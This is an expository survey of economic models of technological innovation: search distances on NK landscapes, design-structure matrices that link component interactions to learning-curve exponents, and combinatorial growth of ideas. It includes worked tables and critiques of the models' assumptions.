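In *Optimal search on a technology landscape*, Kauffman, Lobo and Macready (2000) used this picture to study the economic problem of how far from its current design a firm should search. The firm can try designs at any distance d, where d is the number of components it changes. More distant designs cost more to try because they differ more from what the firm already does. They also applied for a US patent on the method, and the application, *Method for optimal search on a technology landscape* (2001), sets out the model in full.

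They assume that an attempt at distance d costs c = a × d, where a is the cost per changed component. Performance is measured in standard deviations from the average of all designs. If the current design has performance z, designs at distance d follow a normal distribution with

mean = ρ^d × z and variance = 1 − ρ^(2d)

Here ρ is the correlation between neighbours, which is close to 1 on a smooth landscape and 0 on a fully rugged one. As d increases, the mean moves from z towards zero, the average of all designs, and the spread widens. This shift towards the average helps a firm with a poor design and hurts a firm with a good one.

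For each distance, the firm calculates a reservation price, a term that economists use for the point at which a searcher should stop. It is the current performance at which the expected improvement from one attempt would exactly cover the cost. If the firm doesn't discount future gains, the reservation price z_c(d) is the solution of

c(d) = ∫ (θ − z_c) dF_d(θ), taken over all θ above z_c

where θ is the performance of the new design and F_d is its distribution at distance d. The integral counts only improvements, because the firm discards anything worse. The firm should search at the distance with the highest reservation price. If its current design is better than every reservation price, it should stop searching.

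The table below applies these assumptions to a single attempt, with ρ = 0.9 and a cost of 0.01 standard deviations per changed component. The poor design is one standard deviation below average and the good design is two above.

| Components changed | Poor design: chance of improvement | Poor design: expected gain minus cost | Good design: chance of improvement | Good design: expected gain minus cost |
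|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 0.22 | 32% | 0.08 |
| 5 | 69% | 0.52 | 16% | 0.02 |
| 20 | 81% | 0.78 | 4% | −0.18 |
| 50 | 84% | 0.58 | 2% | −0.49 |

Of these distances, the firm with the poor design does best by changing 20 components. Changing 50 would bring slightly larger improvements, but the difference would not cover the extra cost. The firm with the good design should change just one. If it changed 20, the new design would be better only about once in 25 attempts.

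In simulations with N = 100, Kauffman and colleagues sampled 5,000 designs at each distance from poor, average and good starting points. On the smoothest landscape, the best search distance from an average design was about 50 components, but it fell to about five with somewhat more interactions between components. From a good design, the best search distance was always short.

The model produces diminishing returns without treating attempts as independent draws from one distribution. Each success raises z, which lowers the chance and expected size of the next improvement at every distance. Eventually no attempt is worth its cost. In *Landscapes*, Lobo and Macready (1999) use the same reasoning to distinguish major innovations from minor improvements by how far away a firm decides to search.

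The mathematics describes a design's surroundings by averages over many possible landscapes, so a firm in the model is never trapped at a local optimum. The firm stops searching because further attempts cost too much, whereas at a real local optimum no one-component change would improve the design, even if trying it were free. Kauffman and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation works well for rugged landscapes but can be inaccurate for smooth ones, where they find the longest optimal distances.

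The rule for choosing a distance also comes from a simpler problem. Martin Weitzman proved it in 1979 for a searcher choosing among boxes with independent contents. In the landscape model, however, every success moves the firm and changes what it can expect at all distances. The table shows that the general advice to search far from a poor design and near a good one does not depend on the exact rule, but the calculated distances may.

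A linear cost function probably understates the cost of long jumps. Changing 20 components of an aircraft engine at once could easily cost more than 20 separate changes, because engineers would have to make all the new parts work together before testing anything. Kauffman and colleagues note that other cost functions fit the model equally well, and a steeper one would favour searching closer to the current design.

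They suggest that the model may describe the history of aircraft. They quote Dyson's estimate that thousands of designs flew in the 1920s and 1930s, and only a few hundred survived to form the basis of modern aviation. This history fits the model but would also fit other explanations, such as competition driving weaker manufacturers out of business.

### Firms that keep innovating

Daniel Levinthal applied the NK model to organisations in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997). In his version, the components are features of a firm, such as its pricing or production methods, and the firm changes them one at a time. On a rugged landscape, firms that start with different features end at different local optima, so they can remain different even when they face the same market. Levinthal found that firms whose features interact strongly have more trouble adapting when conditions change, because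 small adjustments no longer lead to a good new combination. *The Value of Moderate Obsession* lists his article among a substantial body of research that treats organisational decisions as search on a rugged landscape.

Lobo, Miller and Fontana (2004), in *Neutrality in Technological Landscapes*, raised a problem with this research. Because firms mostly search locally, the models predict that they will often get stuck. Yet firms in market economies routinely improve their products and processes, as the economist William Baumol had emphasised.

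Many changes to a design neither help nor harm its performance. The basic NK model has no neutral changes, since no two designs perform exactly the same. But real firms can't measure performance so precisely, and different designs may do a job equally well. If a firm accepts neutral changes, it can drift through equally good designs until it reaches one with a better neighbour, so an apparent peak may be part of a long, level ridge.

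Lobo and colleagues tested the idea by dividing the range of performance from 0 to 1 into 10, 15, 20 or 25 equal bins. The searcher treated designs in the same bin as equally good and rejected a change only if it led to a lower bin. They ran a thousand searches for each setting on landscapes with 100 components and four degrees of ruggedness.

Neutral changes led to better designs only on the most rugged landscape, where the correlation between neighbours was 0.2. On the smoother ones, the searcher wasted time wandering within a bin and tended to end with a worse design than ordinary local search. By the paper's formula for the correlation, the most rugged landscape has a K of about 79, so each component's contribution depends on about 79 of the 99 others. Even the smoothest has a K of about 29. The simulations therefore give no reason to expect neutral changes to help much when each component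 of a technology interacts with only a few others.

The bins were also very wide, each covering 0.1, while the standard deviation of performance across designs with 100 components is only about 0.03. Almost all above-average designs therefore count as equally good, which is a strong assumption about how little firms can measure. However, Lobo and colleagues point out that their method may not produce the long connected ridges the idea depends on, and that models built to include such ridges could show a larger benefit.

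Even where a ridge exists, drifting along it is slow because the searcher moves at random and often goes back the way it came. In the simplest case, a single path of L steps, the chance that the searcher has not reached the end after t steps is proportional to L/√t, according to Lobo and colleagues. Making that chance ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as many steps.

Lobo and colleagues' clearest practical example is refactoring, in which programmers rewrite software without changing what it does. The new code may be easier to extend. They acknowledge that the change stops being neutral once programmers aim for that benefit. Refactoring then looks more like deliberate redesign than random drift.

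The fact that firms keep innovating is also weaker evidence against the NK model than it may seem, because the model predicts a permanent stop only when firms keep improving one fixed set of components under fixed conditions. New materials add designs to the landscape, and changes in prices or customers' needs alter the performance of existing ones. Kauffman and Levin describe a similar idea from the biologist John Gillespie. When the environment changes slightly, a locally optimal DNA sequence may become only the third or fourth best among its neighbours, and a few improvements then lead to a new local optimum. An engine maker could likewise keep making short bursts of progress if fuel prices or noise rules changed every few years.

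## How interaction density sets the rate of improvement

Local search on an NK landscape stops at a local optimum, whereas a power-law learning curve keeps falling, however slowly. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute developed another model of interacting components, in which interactions slow improvement but don't necessarily stop it.

### Production recipes

*Technology Modelling and Technology Innovation* (Bonomi and Marchisio, 2016) traces the idea to a conversation at the institute in the second half of the 1980s. The economist Brian Arthur told Stuart Kauffman that economists had no fundamental theory of technological change and treated new technologies as if they fell from the sky. Kauffman later joined a team that adapted the NK model to production, replacing genes with the operations that make up a process.

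In *The Production Recipes Approach to Modeling Technological Innovation* (1998; journal version 2000), Auerswald, Kauffman and colleagues call the complete description of such a process a recipe. Bonomi and Marchisio give the example of heat treatment, in which the operator chooses a final temperature, heating speed, holding time and cooling speed. A recipe contains one choice for each. If each had ten possible settings, there would be 10,000 recipes, and two would be similar if they differed in only one or two settings. When a firm changes one operation, the costs of the operations that interact with it change too.

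Auerswald and colleagues used this model to simulate learning on the shop floor, varying its parameters to see how the learning curves changed. They report that the curves match observed data if the parameters are correctly chosen. McNerney and colleagues describe the same result more cautiously, writing that the simulated curves looked like power laws under some circumstances. The match shows that the model can produce realistic curves, but it is weaker evidence that firms learn this way, because the curves depended on the values chosen for the model's six parameters.

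McNerney and colleagues (2011) simplified the model to derive the slope of the curve mathematically instead of estimating it from a simulation. They assumed an unlimited production run and one attempt per unit of output, which makes the number of attempts equal to cumulative production. They also gave every component an infinite number of possible versions. This last change affects the results most, because it means a firm never runs out of possible improvements.

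### The matrix and the four steps

The simplified model represents interactions with a design structure matrix, a table engineers use to understand and improve complex manufacturing and development processes. The matrix has one row and one column for each component. An entry in row i and column j means that changing component j affects component i. The diagonal is always full because changing a component affects its own cost. One of the matrices that McNerney and colleagues print describes a car brake system with 13 components.

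The matrix below describes another much simplified engine. A hotter flame requires new blades and new cooling, and new blades require new cooling, but engineers can change the cooling without changing anything else.

| | Changing the cooling | Changing the blades | Changing the flame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affects the cooling | yes | yes | yes |
| Affects the blades | no | yes | yes |
| Affects the flame | no | no | yes |
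| Connectivity (d) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A component's connectivity, d, is the number of entries in its column. This is the number of components, including itself, that are affected when it changes.

Each attempt in the model has four steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Use the matrix to find all the components that a change to it affects.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of them.
4. Add up the new costs. If the total is lower than the old total for the same components, keep all the new costs. Otherwise, keep all the old ones.

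Suppose that the blades cost $40 and the cooling $20, and that a change to the blades cuts their cost to $25 but raises the cooling cost to $45. The total rises from $60 to $70, so the firm rejects the change and loses the cheaper blades. Interactions slow the search because the firm must accept or reject both cost changes together.

### Deriving the improvement exponent

The mathematics is simplest when every component has the same connectivity. Take d = 3, and suppose that the costs of possible versions lie evenly between 0 and 1, which corresponds to a difficulty exponent γ of 1. If the three components that an attempt changes now cost C in total, the attempt succeeds when three new random numbers add up to less than C. As long as C is no more than 1, the probability is

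C³/6

The three new costs are the coordinates of a random point in a cube, and an attempt succeeds if the point falls inside a small pyramid in one corner. One attempt in 222 succeeds if C is 0.3, and one in 1,778 if C is 0.15. Halving C makes success eight times rarer because all three new costs have to be low at the same time.

For other values of d and γ, each new cost is below C with a probability proportional to C^γ. The chance that d independent costs are all this low is proportional to C^(γd). Requiring their sum to be below C is stricter, but it only changes the constant of proportionality. A successful attempt saves C/(γd + 1) on average, so the saving is proportional to C. When γd = 3, it is a quarter of the old cost.

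Since all components have the same connectivity, the cost of the components in one attempt is, on average, a fixed share of the technology's total cost, c. Multiplying the chance of success by the saving gives the expected change per attempt:

dc/dm ∝ −c^(γd) × c = −c^(γd+1)

Dividing both sides by c^(γd+1) shows that c^(−γd) rises by the same amount with every attempt. After many attempts it is proportional to m, so

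c ∝ m^(−1/(γd))

The improvement exponent α is thus 1/(γd). When d = 1, this is Muth's one-component result. McNerney and colleagues compared their formula with simulations of 10 and 30 components, using connectivities of 1 and 4. The formula predicted the long-run slope correctly, but approximations in its derivation made its predicted costs consistently somewhat higher than the simulated average.

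The table shows the formula's results for γ = 1. Its second column gives the chance of success when each component in the attempt costs 0.1.

| Connectivity (d) | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Total attempts needed to halve the cost | Total attempts needed to cut it tenfold | Progress ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 2 times as many | 10 times as many | 50% |
| 3 | 1 in 222 | 8 times as many | 1,000 times as many | 79% |
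| 6 | about 1 in 15,000 | 64 times as many | 1 million times as many | 89% |
| 10 | about 1 in 3.6 million | 1,024 times as many | 10 billion times as many | 93% |

Halving the cost requires multiplying the total number of attempts by 2^d, where d is the number of components that a change affects. After 1,000 attempts, an industry would need 7,000 more to halve its cost if d = 3, and more than a million more if d = 10.

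### What a typical learning curve implies

McNerney and colleagues point out that γd = 3 gives roughly the typical progress ratio of 80%. This could mean that γ is 1 and each change affects three components, or equally that γ is 3 and components do not interact, as in Muth's model. The slope of a learning curve depends only on the product γd, so the curve alone cannot show whether interactions caused the slowing.

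The product of d and γ also has to be fairly small. For a technology with a d of 10 to have a progress ratio of 80%, γ would have to be about 0.3. If the chance that a random version of a component costs less than a fraction c of the worst version were exactly c^0.3, a quarter of random versions would cost less than 1% as much as the worst. Few engineers would say this describes their work. So either few interactions matter, or engineers who improve highly connected technologies at the typical rate are doing something better than random search.

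### The number of components

The total number of components, n, does not appear in the exponent. A technology with 30 components needs about three times as many attempts as one with 10 to reach the same average cost per component, because each attempt changes a smaller part of the whole. This factor is constant, so once both technologies are well into their decline, doubling the number of attempts cuts their costs by the same percentage.

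A larger n also prolongs the early part of the curve, which on logarithmic axes is nearly flat before it bends down towards its long-run slope. If every component begins at its highest possible cost, almost any change is an improvement, but the first few attempts leave most components untouched, so total cost hardly falls. The formula describes this early phase well for small d but underestimates the bend for large d.

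The number of components, n, affects the rate of improvement if connectivity, d, grows with it, just as the complexity catastrophe in NK landscapes depends on K growing with N. If every component affected every other, d would equal n, and adding components would directly lower the exponent.

### Bottlenecks and design complexity

In a real technology, some changes affect many more components than others do. The engine's cooling has a connectivity of 1, the blades 2 and the flame 3. The components improve at different speeds, and the slowest eventually accounts for most of the cost, so averaging their connectivities would not give the long-run rate of improvement.

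A component's cost can change when engineers change that component or another one that affects it. The cooling gets a new cost when they change the cooling, the blades or the flame. An attempt on the cooling involves one new cost, while attempts on the blades or the flame involve two or three and succeed less often as costs fall. In the long run, the cooling therefore improves at the rate for d = 1. The blades get a new cost from attempts on the blades (d = 2) or the flame (d = 3), so they improve at the rate for d = 2. The flame gets a new cost only from attempts on the flame, so it improves at the rate for d = 3.

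For each component, then, the relevant number is the lowest connectivity among the components that affect it, itself included. The design complexity, d*, is the highest of these numbers:

d* = max over i of (min over j of d_j)

Here i runs over all components, and j over those that affect i. For the engine, the three minimums are 1, 2 and 3, so d* is 3. The improvement exponent is 1/(γd*). McNerney and colleagues support this rule with an argument about the slowest component and with simulations. They write that it gave the correct average rate in every case they studied, but this is not a general proof.

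The next table shows roughly how the bottleneck takes over. Each component starts at $100, γ is 1, and the calculation ignores constant factors.

| Increase in total attempts | Cooling | Blades | Flame | Total | Flame's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 | $300.00 | 33% |
| 1,000 times | $0.10 | $3.16 | $10.00 | $13.26 | 75% |
| 1 million times | less than $0.01 | $0.10 | $1.00 | $1.10 | 91% |

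Suppose the engineers could change the flame without affecting the cooling. The flame's connectivity would fall to 2, and so would d*. After a millionfold increase in attempts, the total would be about $0.20 instead of $1.10. If they instead removed the effect of the blades on the cooling, d* would stay at 3, because the flame would still affect all three components. Both changes remove one interaction and leave the same average connectivity, but only the first raises the long-run rate of improvement. Counting a technology's interactions is therefore a poor substitute for calculating d*, whether the aim is to test the model or to speed up the technology's improvement by redesigning it.

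Oddly, the rule also means that adding an interaction can lower d*. Suppose that changing the cooling also gave the flame a new cost. Then d* would fall from 3 to 2, because the flame could now improve through attempts that involve only two components. In the model, every affected component gets a new random cost and the firm keeps the result only if the total falls, so a disturbance is also an opportunity. Engineers would rarely see an extra dependency this way, because if they could find a cheaper flame while working on the cooling, they could presumably have looked for it directly. The model rules out that direct search by assuming that every change to a component disturbs all the components in its column, whereas in practice some changes to a flame would not affect the blades.

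### Steady and erratic improvement

Two technologies with the same d* can have very different histories. McNerney and colleagues simulated three designs with seven components each, running each design 50,000 times. In the first, four components tied for slowest, each with a minimum connectivity of 2. Its cost fell fairly smoothly. In the second, the slowest component had a minimum of 4 and the next slowest had 2. Its cost stayed level for long periods and then dropped sharply. The third design had two bottleneck components, and its result was in between.

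When several components are equally slow, the total improves more steadily than it does with a single bottleneck, because the components improve at different times and their irregular progress averages out.

The drops are also larger than they would be if the affected components always improved together. By the time an attempt on the engine's flame succeeds, the cooling and the blades usually cost very little, so the old total is close to the cost of the flame alone. The successful draw divides a smaller total among all three components, which leaves the flame, on average, at a quarter of its old cost. The cooling and the blades become more expensive, but engineers can soon bring their costs down again through attempts that don't involve the flame. The next success with the flame will take much longer, because at a quarter of the old cost, and with the other two components cheap again, an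 attempt on it is only 1/64 as likely to succeed as before.

The timing of improvements depends heavily on luck, so two firms could start with the same design, make the same number of attempts and have very different costs for a long time. McNerney and colleagues interpret this as historical contingency. In such designs, the cost at any moment depends more on the random outcomes of particular attempts than on the underlying trend.

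In the simulations, after an unusually large improvement in the bottleneck, the next slowest component dominates the cost for a while. That component has a lower minimum connectivity, so the technology temporarily improves faster than its long-run rate. This suggests that a forecaster who fitted a power law to those years would overestimate later improvement.

### How the model differs from NK landscapes

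Both models have a number for how densely components interact, but K and d count different things. K, which counts the other components that affect a given one, is the number of entries in that component's row of the matrix, leaving out the diagonal. Connectivity is the number of entries in the column, with the diagonal included. Every interaction appears once in some row and once in some column, so the averages are related by

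average d = average K + 1

A single component's K and d can differ widely. In the engine matrix, no other component affects the flame, so its K is 0, but changing the flame affects everything, so its d is 3. The cooling has a K of 2 and a d of 1. The flame is the bottleneck, although K alone would suggest that it is the easiest component to improve.

A larger difference is that each design in an NK landscape has a fixed performance, so repeating a failed change to the same design gives the same result. In the model of McNerney and colleagues, each attempt draws new costs, even when it changes the same component as before. However cheap the technology has become, the next attempt always has some chance of making it cheaper. Progress therefore slows but never stops, because there are no local optima.

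The models therefore differ on what more attempts would achieve after a long period without improvement. At a local optimum in an NK landscape, no number of further single-component attempts improves the design. In the design-structure model with γd* = 3, the average cost still halves each time total attempts rise eightfold, even if there has been no recent improvement. The models also differ on the effect of interactions. In NK landscapes, the number of interactions affects how good the final design is, and having a few can make it better. In the design-structure model, a higher d never helps if all components have the same connectivity.

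Neither model uses observations to establish whether real technologies have local optima. The NK model has them because each component has only a few possible versions and the search changes one component at a time. McNerney and colleagues exclude them by assuming that the number of versions is infinite. A firm that wants a cheaper way to move a box across a room has more options than a forklift and a conveyor belt, but the number of really different methods is limited. If three interacting steps had ten versions each, there would be only 1,000 combinations to try. The power law could then hold only while good untried combinations remained.

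### Costs that add up and costs that cannot fall to zero

The firm's decision rule depends on total cost being the sum of component costs. If engineers change the blades and the cooling, they only have to compare the combined cost of those two parts before and after the change, because nothing else in the total has changed. McNerney and colleagues note that any other measure of performance would work if it also adds up across components. Weight adds up this way, and the parts' chances of causing a breakdown roughly do if they are all small. Efficiency usually does not. An aircraft engine's overall efficiency is approximately the efficiency with which it turns fuel into power multiplied by the efficiency with which it turns power into thrust. The value of improving one depends on the level of the other, so engineers can't judge a change by looking only at the parts it affects.

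The assumption that costs can approach zero simplifies the mathematics but cannot be true of most products. Suppose a product costs $100, of which $20 is for raw material that no redesign can save. If γd* = 3, the other $80 halves with every eightfold increase in total attempts. The total cost falls from $100 to $60, $40, $30 and then $25, with successive reductions of 40%, 33%, 25% and 17%. An observer who did not know about the fixed material cost might think that the design had become more complex.

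### A fixed matrix, and one drawn at the right scale

The interactions in the model never change, although McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that engineers often improve a technology by changing them. They suggest calculating d* for a series of historical designs and checking whether the improvement exponent rose when d* fell. Bonomi and Marchisio make a related criticism of the original recipes model. A fixed set of operations suits learning by doing, in which a firm adjusts an existing process, but research and development can replace the operations themselves, and then no single matrix can describe both the old technology and the new one.

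It is also unclear how finely to divide a technology. A matrix can list whole systems, such as a car's electrical and fuel systems, or every part. McNerney and colleagues note in a footnote that these two choices will generally give different values of d*. For example, Bonomi and Marchisio's simplified description of how factories make taps and valves has nine operations, one of which is chrome plating. A more detailed description splits chrome plating into degreasing, depositing nickel and depositing chrome.

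Suppose that changing any of these three steps requires adjusting the other two, and that plating affects nothing else in the factory. Plating then has a d of 1 in the coarse matrix, while each step has a d of 3 in the detailed one. Both matrices describe the same factory, so they should give the same rate of improvement, and they can if γ also differs. If each step has a γ of 1, the chance that random new versions of all three cost less than c in total is proportional to c³. Plating as a whole therefore has a γ of 3, which makes the product γd equal to 3 in both matrices.

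This makes the model harder to test. McNerney and colleagues propose calculating d* for many technologies and comparing it with their historical rates of improvement, assuming that γ is constant or averages out. The plating example shows that γ cannot be constant if one researcher lists systems and another lists parts, so the matrices would all need a similar level of detail. Jessika Trancik, a co-author of the model, told MIT News that for now it was most useful for comparing technologies with similar components but different design complexity, such as different approaches to solar cells. Similar components make it more plausible that γ is similar too.

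Koen Frenken, an economist of innovation who was not involved in the work, suggested to MIT News that researchers could also test the theory by asking people to solve problems of different complexity. The researchers could set the costs and interactions, so they would know both γ and d, and they could count attempts directly. The experiment would show whether people search the way the model assumes, but not whether engineers in an industry do. Basnet and Magee later used data on real technologies to test the effect of interactions.

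### Attempts that ignore what engineers know

As McNerney and colleagues concede, an intelligent designer should do better than the exponent 1/(γd*) implies. Their model draws each new cost from the whole range of possibilities, regardless of the current design.

The power law depends on this assumption. Suppose each attempt instead adjusted the current costs of the affected components by a random percentage, with increases and decreases equally likely. About half of all attempts would then succeed, however low the cost had fallen. Each success would save a similar percentage, so the cost would fall exponentially with the number of attempts. More interactions would no longer reduce the rate, because the chance that several small changes add up to a saving is also about one half.

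This alternative, like a random walk, is too optimistic for a mature technology, while fresh draws probably make success too rare. Until someone specifies how the chance of a useful modification falls as a design improves, the exponent 1/(γd*) is best read as the result for a searcher who starts each attempt without knowing what makes the current version good.

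## Why progress can stay exponential when attempts get harder

Search models with random draws or interacting components predict that each attempt brings a smaller gain than the last. Yet chips, engines and many other technologies have improved by a roughly steady percentage each year for decades. Both can be true if the number of attempts grows fast enough, as in the earlier example of an industry whose total attempts double every year.

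Let performance be the inverse of cost, and take a difficulty exponent γ of 1. Performance then grows with the number of attempts, m, as m^(1/d), where d is connectivity. If total attempts grow exponentially at rate g, so that m is proportional to e^(gt), then

performance ∝ (e^(gt))^(1/d) = e^(gt/d)

Interactions divide the growth rate by d, but performance still grows exponentially. With d = 3, if total attempts grow by 12.5% a year, performance grows by 4% a year. After 50 years the industry has made 361 times as many attempts, and its product is about seven times as good. If it made the same number of attempts every year instead, the yearly gain would be about 3.3% in year 10 and 0.7% in year 50.

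Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the same algebra links Wright's law to Moore's law when production grows exponentially. This algebra does not explain why the number of attempts should multiply year after year.

### A pool of ideas that grows by combination

Basnet and Magee derive the growth in attempts from a growing pool of operating ideas, their term for any design knowledge that can improve a product, such as a working principle, a way of joining components or a trade secret. They distinguish operating ideas from scientific understanding, such as the fact that light inside a dense material reflects back from the surface if it strikes at a shallow enough angle. A fibre that uses this reflection repeatedly to carry messages as light is an operating idea.

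The model has one pool of ideas for all technologies because the same idea can be useful in several of them. Engineers use total internal reflection, for example, in telecommunications, fluorescence microscopy and fingerprinting. Inventors also carry ideas from one field to another by analogy. The Wright brothers compared flying to cycling and saw that a pilot, like a cyclist, has to keep controlling the machine.

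In each time step of the model, every idea takes part in one attempted combination on average. Since a combination needs two ideas, a pool of 100 gives 50 attempts. Each succeeds with probability P and adds one new idea to the pool, so

new pool = old pool × (1 + P/2)

The idea growth rate is therefore

g = ln(1 + P/2)

If P is 0.25, the pool grows by 12.5% per step and g is 0.118. A simulation that started with ten ideas gave 0.116, with an uncertainty of 0.005.

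The exponential growth depends on inventors attempting more combinations as their pool of ideas grows. In the model, inventors with ten ideas try five of the 45 possible pairs, and inventors with a thousand ideas try 500 of the 499,500 possible pairs. If they always made five attempts per step, they would have about 73 ideas after 50 steps, compared with about 3,600 under the model's rule.

Basnet and Magee acknowledge that inventive effort has to rise with the pool of ideas. They support this assumption with the roughly exponential growth of patents, research spending and the number of engineering graduates. These trends don't show that a larger pool caused effort to grow, since research budgets might have risen simply because economies did. The model therefore explains exponential progress partly by assuming that effort grows exponentially.

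### Why some technologies improve faster

Every technology draws on the same pool, but technologies differ in how much they gain from it. Basnet and Magee give the yearly rate of improvement as

rate = A × g/d

Here A measures how strongly performance depends on a design variable, such as the size of a part. If performance is proportional to the variable raised to some power, A is that power, ignoring its sign.

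A blast furnace's capacity grows with its volume, while its cost grows mainly with its surface area. Capacity per dollar is then proportional to length, so A is 1. In cost data, doubling a furnace's capacity raises its cost by about 60%, so capacity per dollar rises by about 25%, close to the 26% increase in length.

Halving the width of a computer chip's features doubles their switching speed and fits four times as many into the same area. Computations per second in a given volume therefore rise eightfold, so A is 3. If the features also become thinner, A could approach 4.

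The table compares two technologies that draw on a pool growing at 0.118 a year. The values of A follow from the scaling arguments above, but the values of d are invented for illustration.

| | Chip-like technology | Furnace-like technology |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling (A) | 3 | 1 |
| Connectivity (d) | 1 | 3 |
| Improvement per year | 42% | 4% |
| Time to double performance | 2.0 years | 17.7 years |
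| Improvement after 20 years | about 1,170 times | 2.2 times |

In both cases the growth is exponential, although someone who watched the second technology for a few years might think it had stalled.

In the data that Basnet and Magee use, the fastest technology improves about 22 times as fast as the slowest. They suggest that d ranges from 1 to perhaps 6, and that A is three to four times as high for chips as for combustion engines. Together, these differences could make the fastest technology improve 18 to 24 times as fast as the slowest. The match is encouraging but is weak evidence for the model, because the upper limit for d is a judgement and the scaling estimates come from a few examples. The model also cannot predict any technology's absolute rate of improvement, since nobody has measured P or knows how many years a time step represents.

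The combustion engine also shows how improvement in a technology could slow while the pool kept growing. An engine's power rises with its volume, but it loses heat through its surface, so power per unit of volume is a − b/s, where s is the engine's length and a and b are constants. If an engine loses a fifth of its power as heat, making it 10% larger raises power per unit of volume by only 2.3%, which corresponds to an A of about 0.25. As the engine grows, both A and the rate of improvement fall towards zero. Basnet and Magee treat power per unit of volume as roughly proportional to size in some conditions, but they concede that a constant A is often only an approximation.

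### When the combinations run out

In the model so far, inventors could combine ideas a and b, then combine the result with a again, and count every repetition as a new idea. Basnet and Magee consider this unrealistic, so they add a rule that a combination can use each basic idea only once. A basic idea is one that first puts a natural effect to practical use, such as optical fibre.

Under this rule, any idea in the pool corresponds to a set of basic ideas. Each of the n basic ideas is either in the set or not, and the empty set does not count, so the largest possible pool is

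2^n − 1

Five basic ideas allow 31 combinations, ten allow 1,023 and twenty allow 1,048,575. At 12.5% growth per step, a pool that starts with ten ideas would reach its limit of 1,023 after about 40 steps. New combinations become harder to find near the limit, so the pool may reach it somewhat later, and its growth follows an S-curve. The pool can contain every combination only if those that fail can succeed later. If some ideas could never work together, the limit would be lower.

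Once the pool is full, more attempts at combining ideas cannot enlarge it, but a single new basic idea roughly doubles the limit on its size. The pool doubles about every six steps, so uninterrupted growth requires a new basic idea about that often.

In the model, these ideas come from science. The simulation begins with ten scientific fields, each with a number for its explanatory power. Scientists combine knowledge from two fields, and if the result explains more than either, it replaces the weaker one. Inventors get a new basic idea whenever the fields' total explanatory power has grown by a factor of R since the last one. R = 1.5 requires a 50% increase, and R = 5 requires a fivefold increase.

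Basnet and Magee ran nine versions seven times each to estimate the uncertainty. P was 0.25 in all of them, so g would have been 0.118 without any limit on combinations.

| Basic ideas at the start | R = 1.5 | R = 3 | R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.123 | 0.055 (stalled repeatedly) | 0.039 (stalled repeatedly) |
| 10 | 0.122 | 0.115 | 0.117 (stalled late) |
| 20 | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.119 |

The two slowest runs started with only 31 possible combinations and soon used them up. Whenever they ran out, growth stopped until science produced another basic idea. The run with ten basic ideas and R = 5 grew smoothly for a long time before it began to stall. With R = 1.5, even five basic ideas were enough to prevent stalls, because new ones arrived before the old combinations ran out.

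Some of these stalls do not show up in the fitted growth rates. The run that stalled late had an average rate of 0.117, almost what it would have been with no limit. Even in the slowest run, an exponential curve accounted for 94% of the variation. A technology's history can therefore fit an exponential curve well and still include long periods of stagnation, and a good fit does not show that the next one is far away. The runs that began with twenty basic ideas are also a weak test of whether science can keep up, because they had more than a million combinations to use first.

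The model also limits science, whose total explanatory power cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the pool of operating ideas. Basnet and Magee justify this by noting that scientists need instruments, and better instruments come from technology. Telescopes, for instance, depended on lens grinding.

Under these two rules, R has a critical value of 2. Each new basic idea requires an R-fold increase in scientific understanding but only about doubles the largest possible pool, which in turn limits understanding. If R is above 2, the requirement eventually outgrows the limit, and both science and technology stop permanently. The smooth runs with R = 3 or 5 would therefore also stop if continued long enough. But the permanent stop depends on the exact form of the rule. Basnet and Magee report similar simulation results when each new basic idea requires a fixed increase in understanding instead of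 a fixed multiple, and that version can continue indefinitely.

They compare the stalled runs with the centuries of slow, halting progress before Britain's rapid growth in the late 18th century. A small initial stock of ideas and infrequent contact with science would produce such a pattern. But they acknowledge that nobody can independently measure the initial number of ideas, so the simulations offer a possible explanation of that history but don't test whether it is correct.

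### Too many ideas to process

US patents give some evidence that inventors work by combining existing technologies. Jones cites research by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas showing that half of US patents in the 19th century combined technologies in a way nobody had patented before, and that over three-quarters have in recent decades. More than 80% of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents.

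Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) modelled this process for a whole economy. He compared inventors to an agricultural research station that cross-pollinates existing plants to develop better varieties. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on the long-run future of innovation, describes how researchers combine two existing ideas and, with enough spending and some luck, obtain a new one. Weitzman's example was Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials for a light bulb filament.

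The number of possible combinations soon becomes enormous. Suppose that inventors start with ten ideas and try every new pair in each step, and a quarter of the attempts succeed. They would have about 30,000 ideas after four steps and more than 100 million after five, if combinations that repeat the same starting ideas counted as new. If they could use each idea in only one attempt per step, they would have 18 after five steps.

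No research workforce could keep trying every pair of ideas for long. Weitzman concluded that the capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth. Jones points out that the number of combinations then has almost no effect on the growth rate, because there are always more than anyone can process.

Basnet and Magee's model limits attempts to one combination per idea, so the limit rises automatically as the pool of ideas grows. If the number of researchers or laboratories grew more slowly than the pool, the growth rate of ideas would fall even with many combinations still untried.

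Jones gives combinations a larger role. He imagines a cookbook containing every recipe that researchers have evaluated. N ingredients, each either included or left out, make 2^N recipes. Most may be useless, but the economy needs only the best one.

If the recipes' productivity has an exponential tail, the productivity of the best recipe grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of recipes. N ingredients can make 2^N recipes, and the logarithm of 2^N is 0.69 × N, so the best recipe's productivity is proportional to the number of ingredients. Going from 100 ingredients to 200 multiplies the number of recipes by about 10³⁰ and doubles productivity. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, so does productivity.

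The result depends on the tail. The table shows what happens if the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year.

| Distribution of productivity | Best recipe with N ingredients | Long-run productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | N | 2% a year |
| Normal | √N | 1% a year |
| Gompertz | log N | falls towards zero |
| Lognormal | roughly e^√N | keeps accelerating |
| Pareto | 2^(N/β) | keeps accelerating |

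Combinatorial search thus gives steady growth for a fairly common family of thin tails, but not for all thin tails. With the Pareto tail that Kortum assumed, steady growth requires only that the number of recipes grow exponentially.

The number of ingredients also has to keep growing at a steady percentage rate. In the simplest version of the model, each researcher evaluates a fixed number of new ingredients a year, so the number of ingredients eventually grows as fast as the research workforce. If the workforce stopped growing, the yearly gain in productivity would stay constant in absolute terms and shrink as a percentage.

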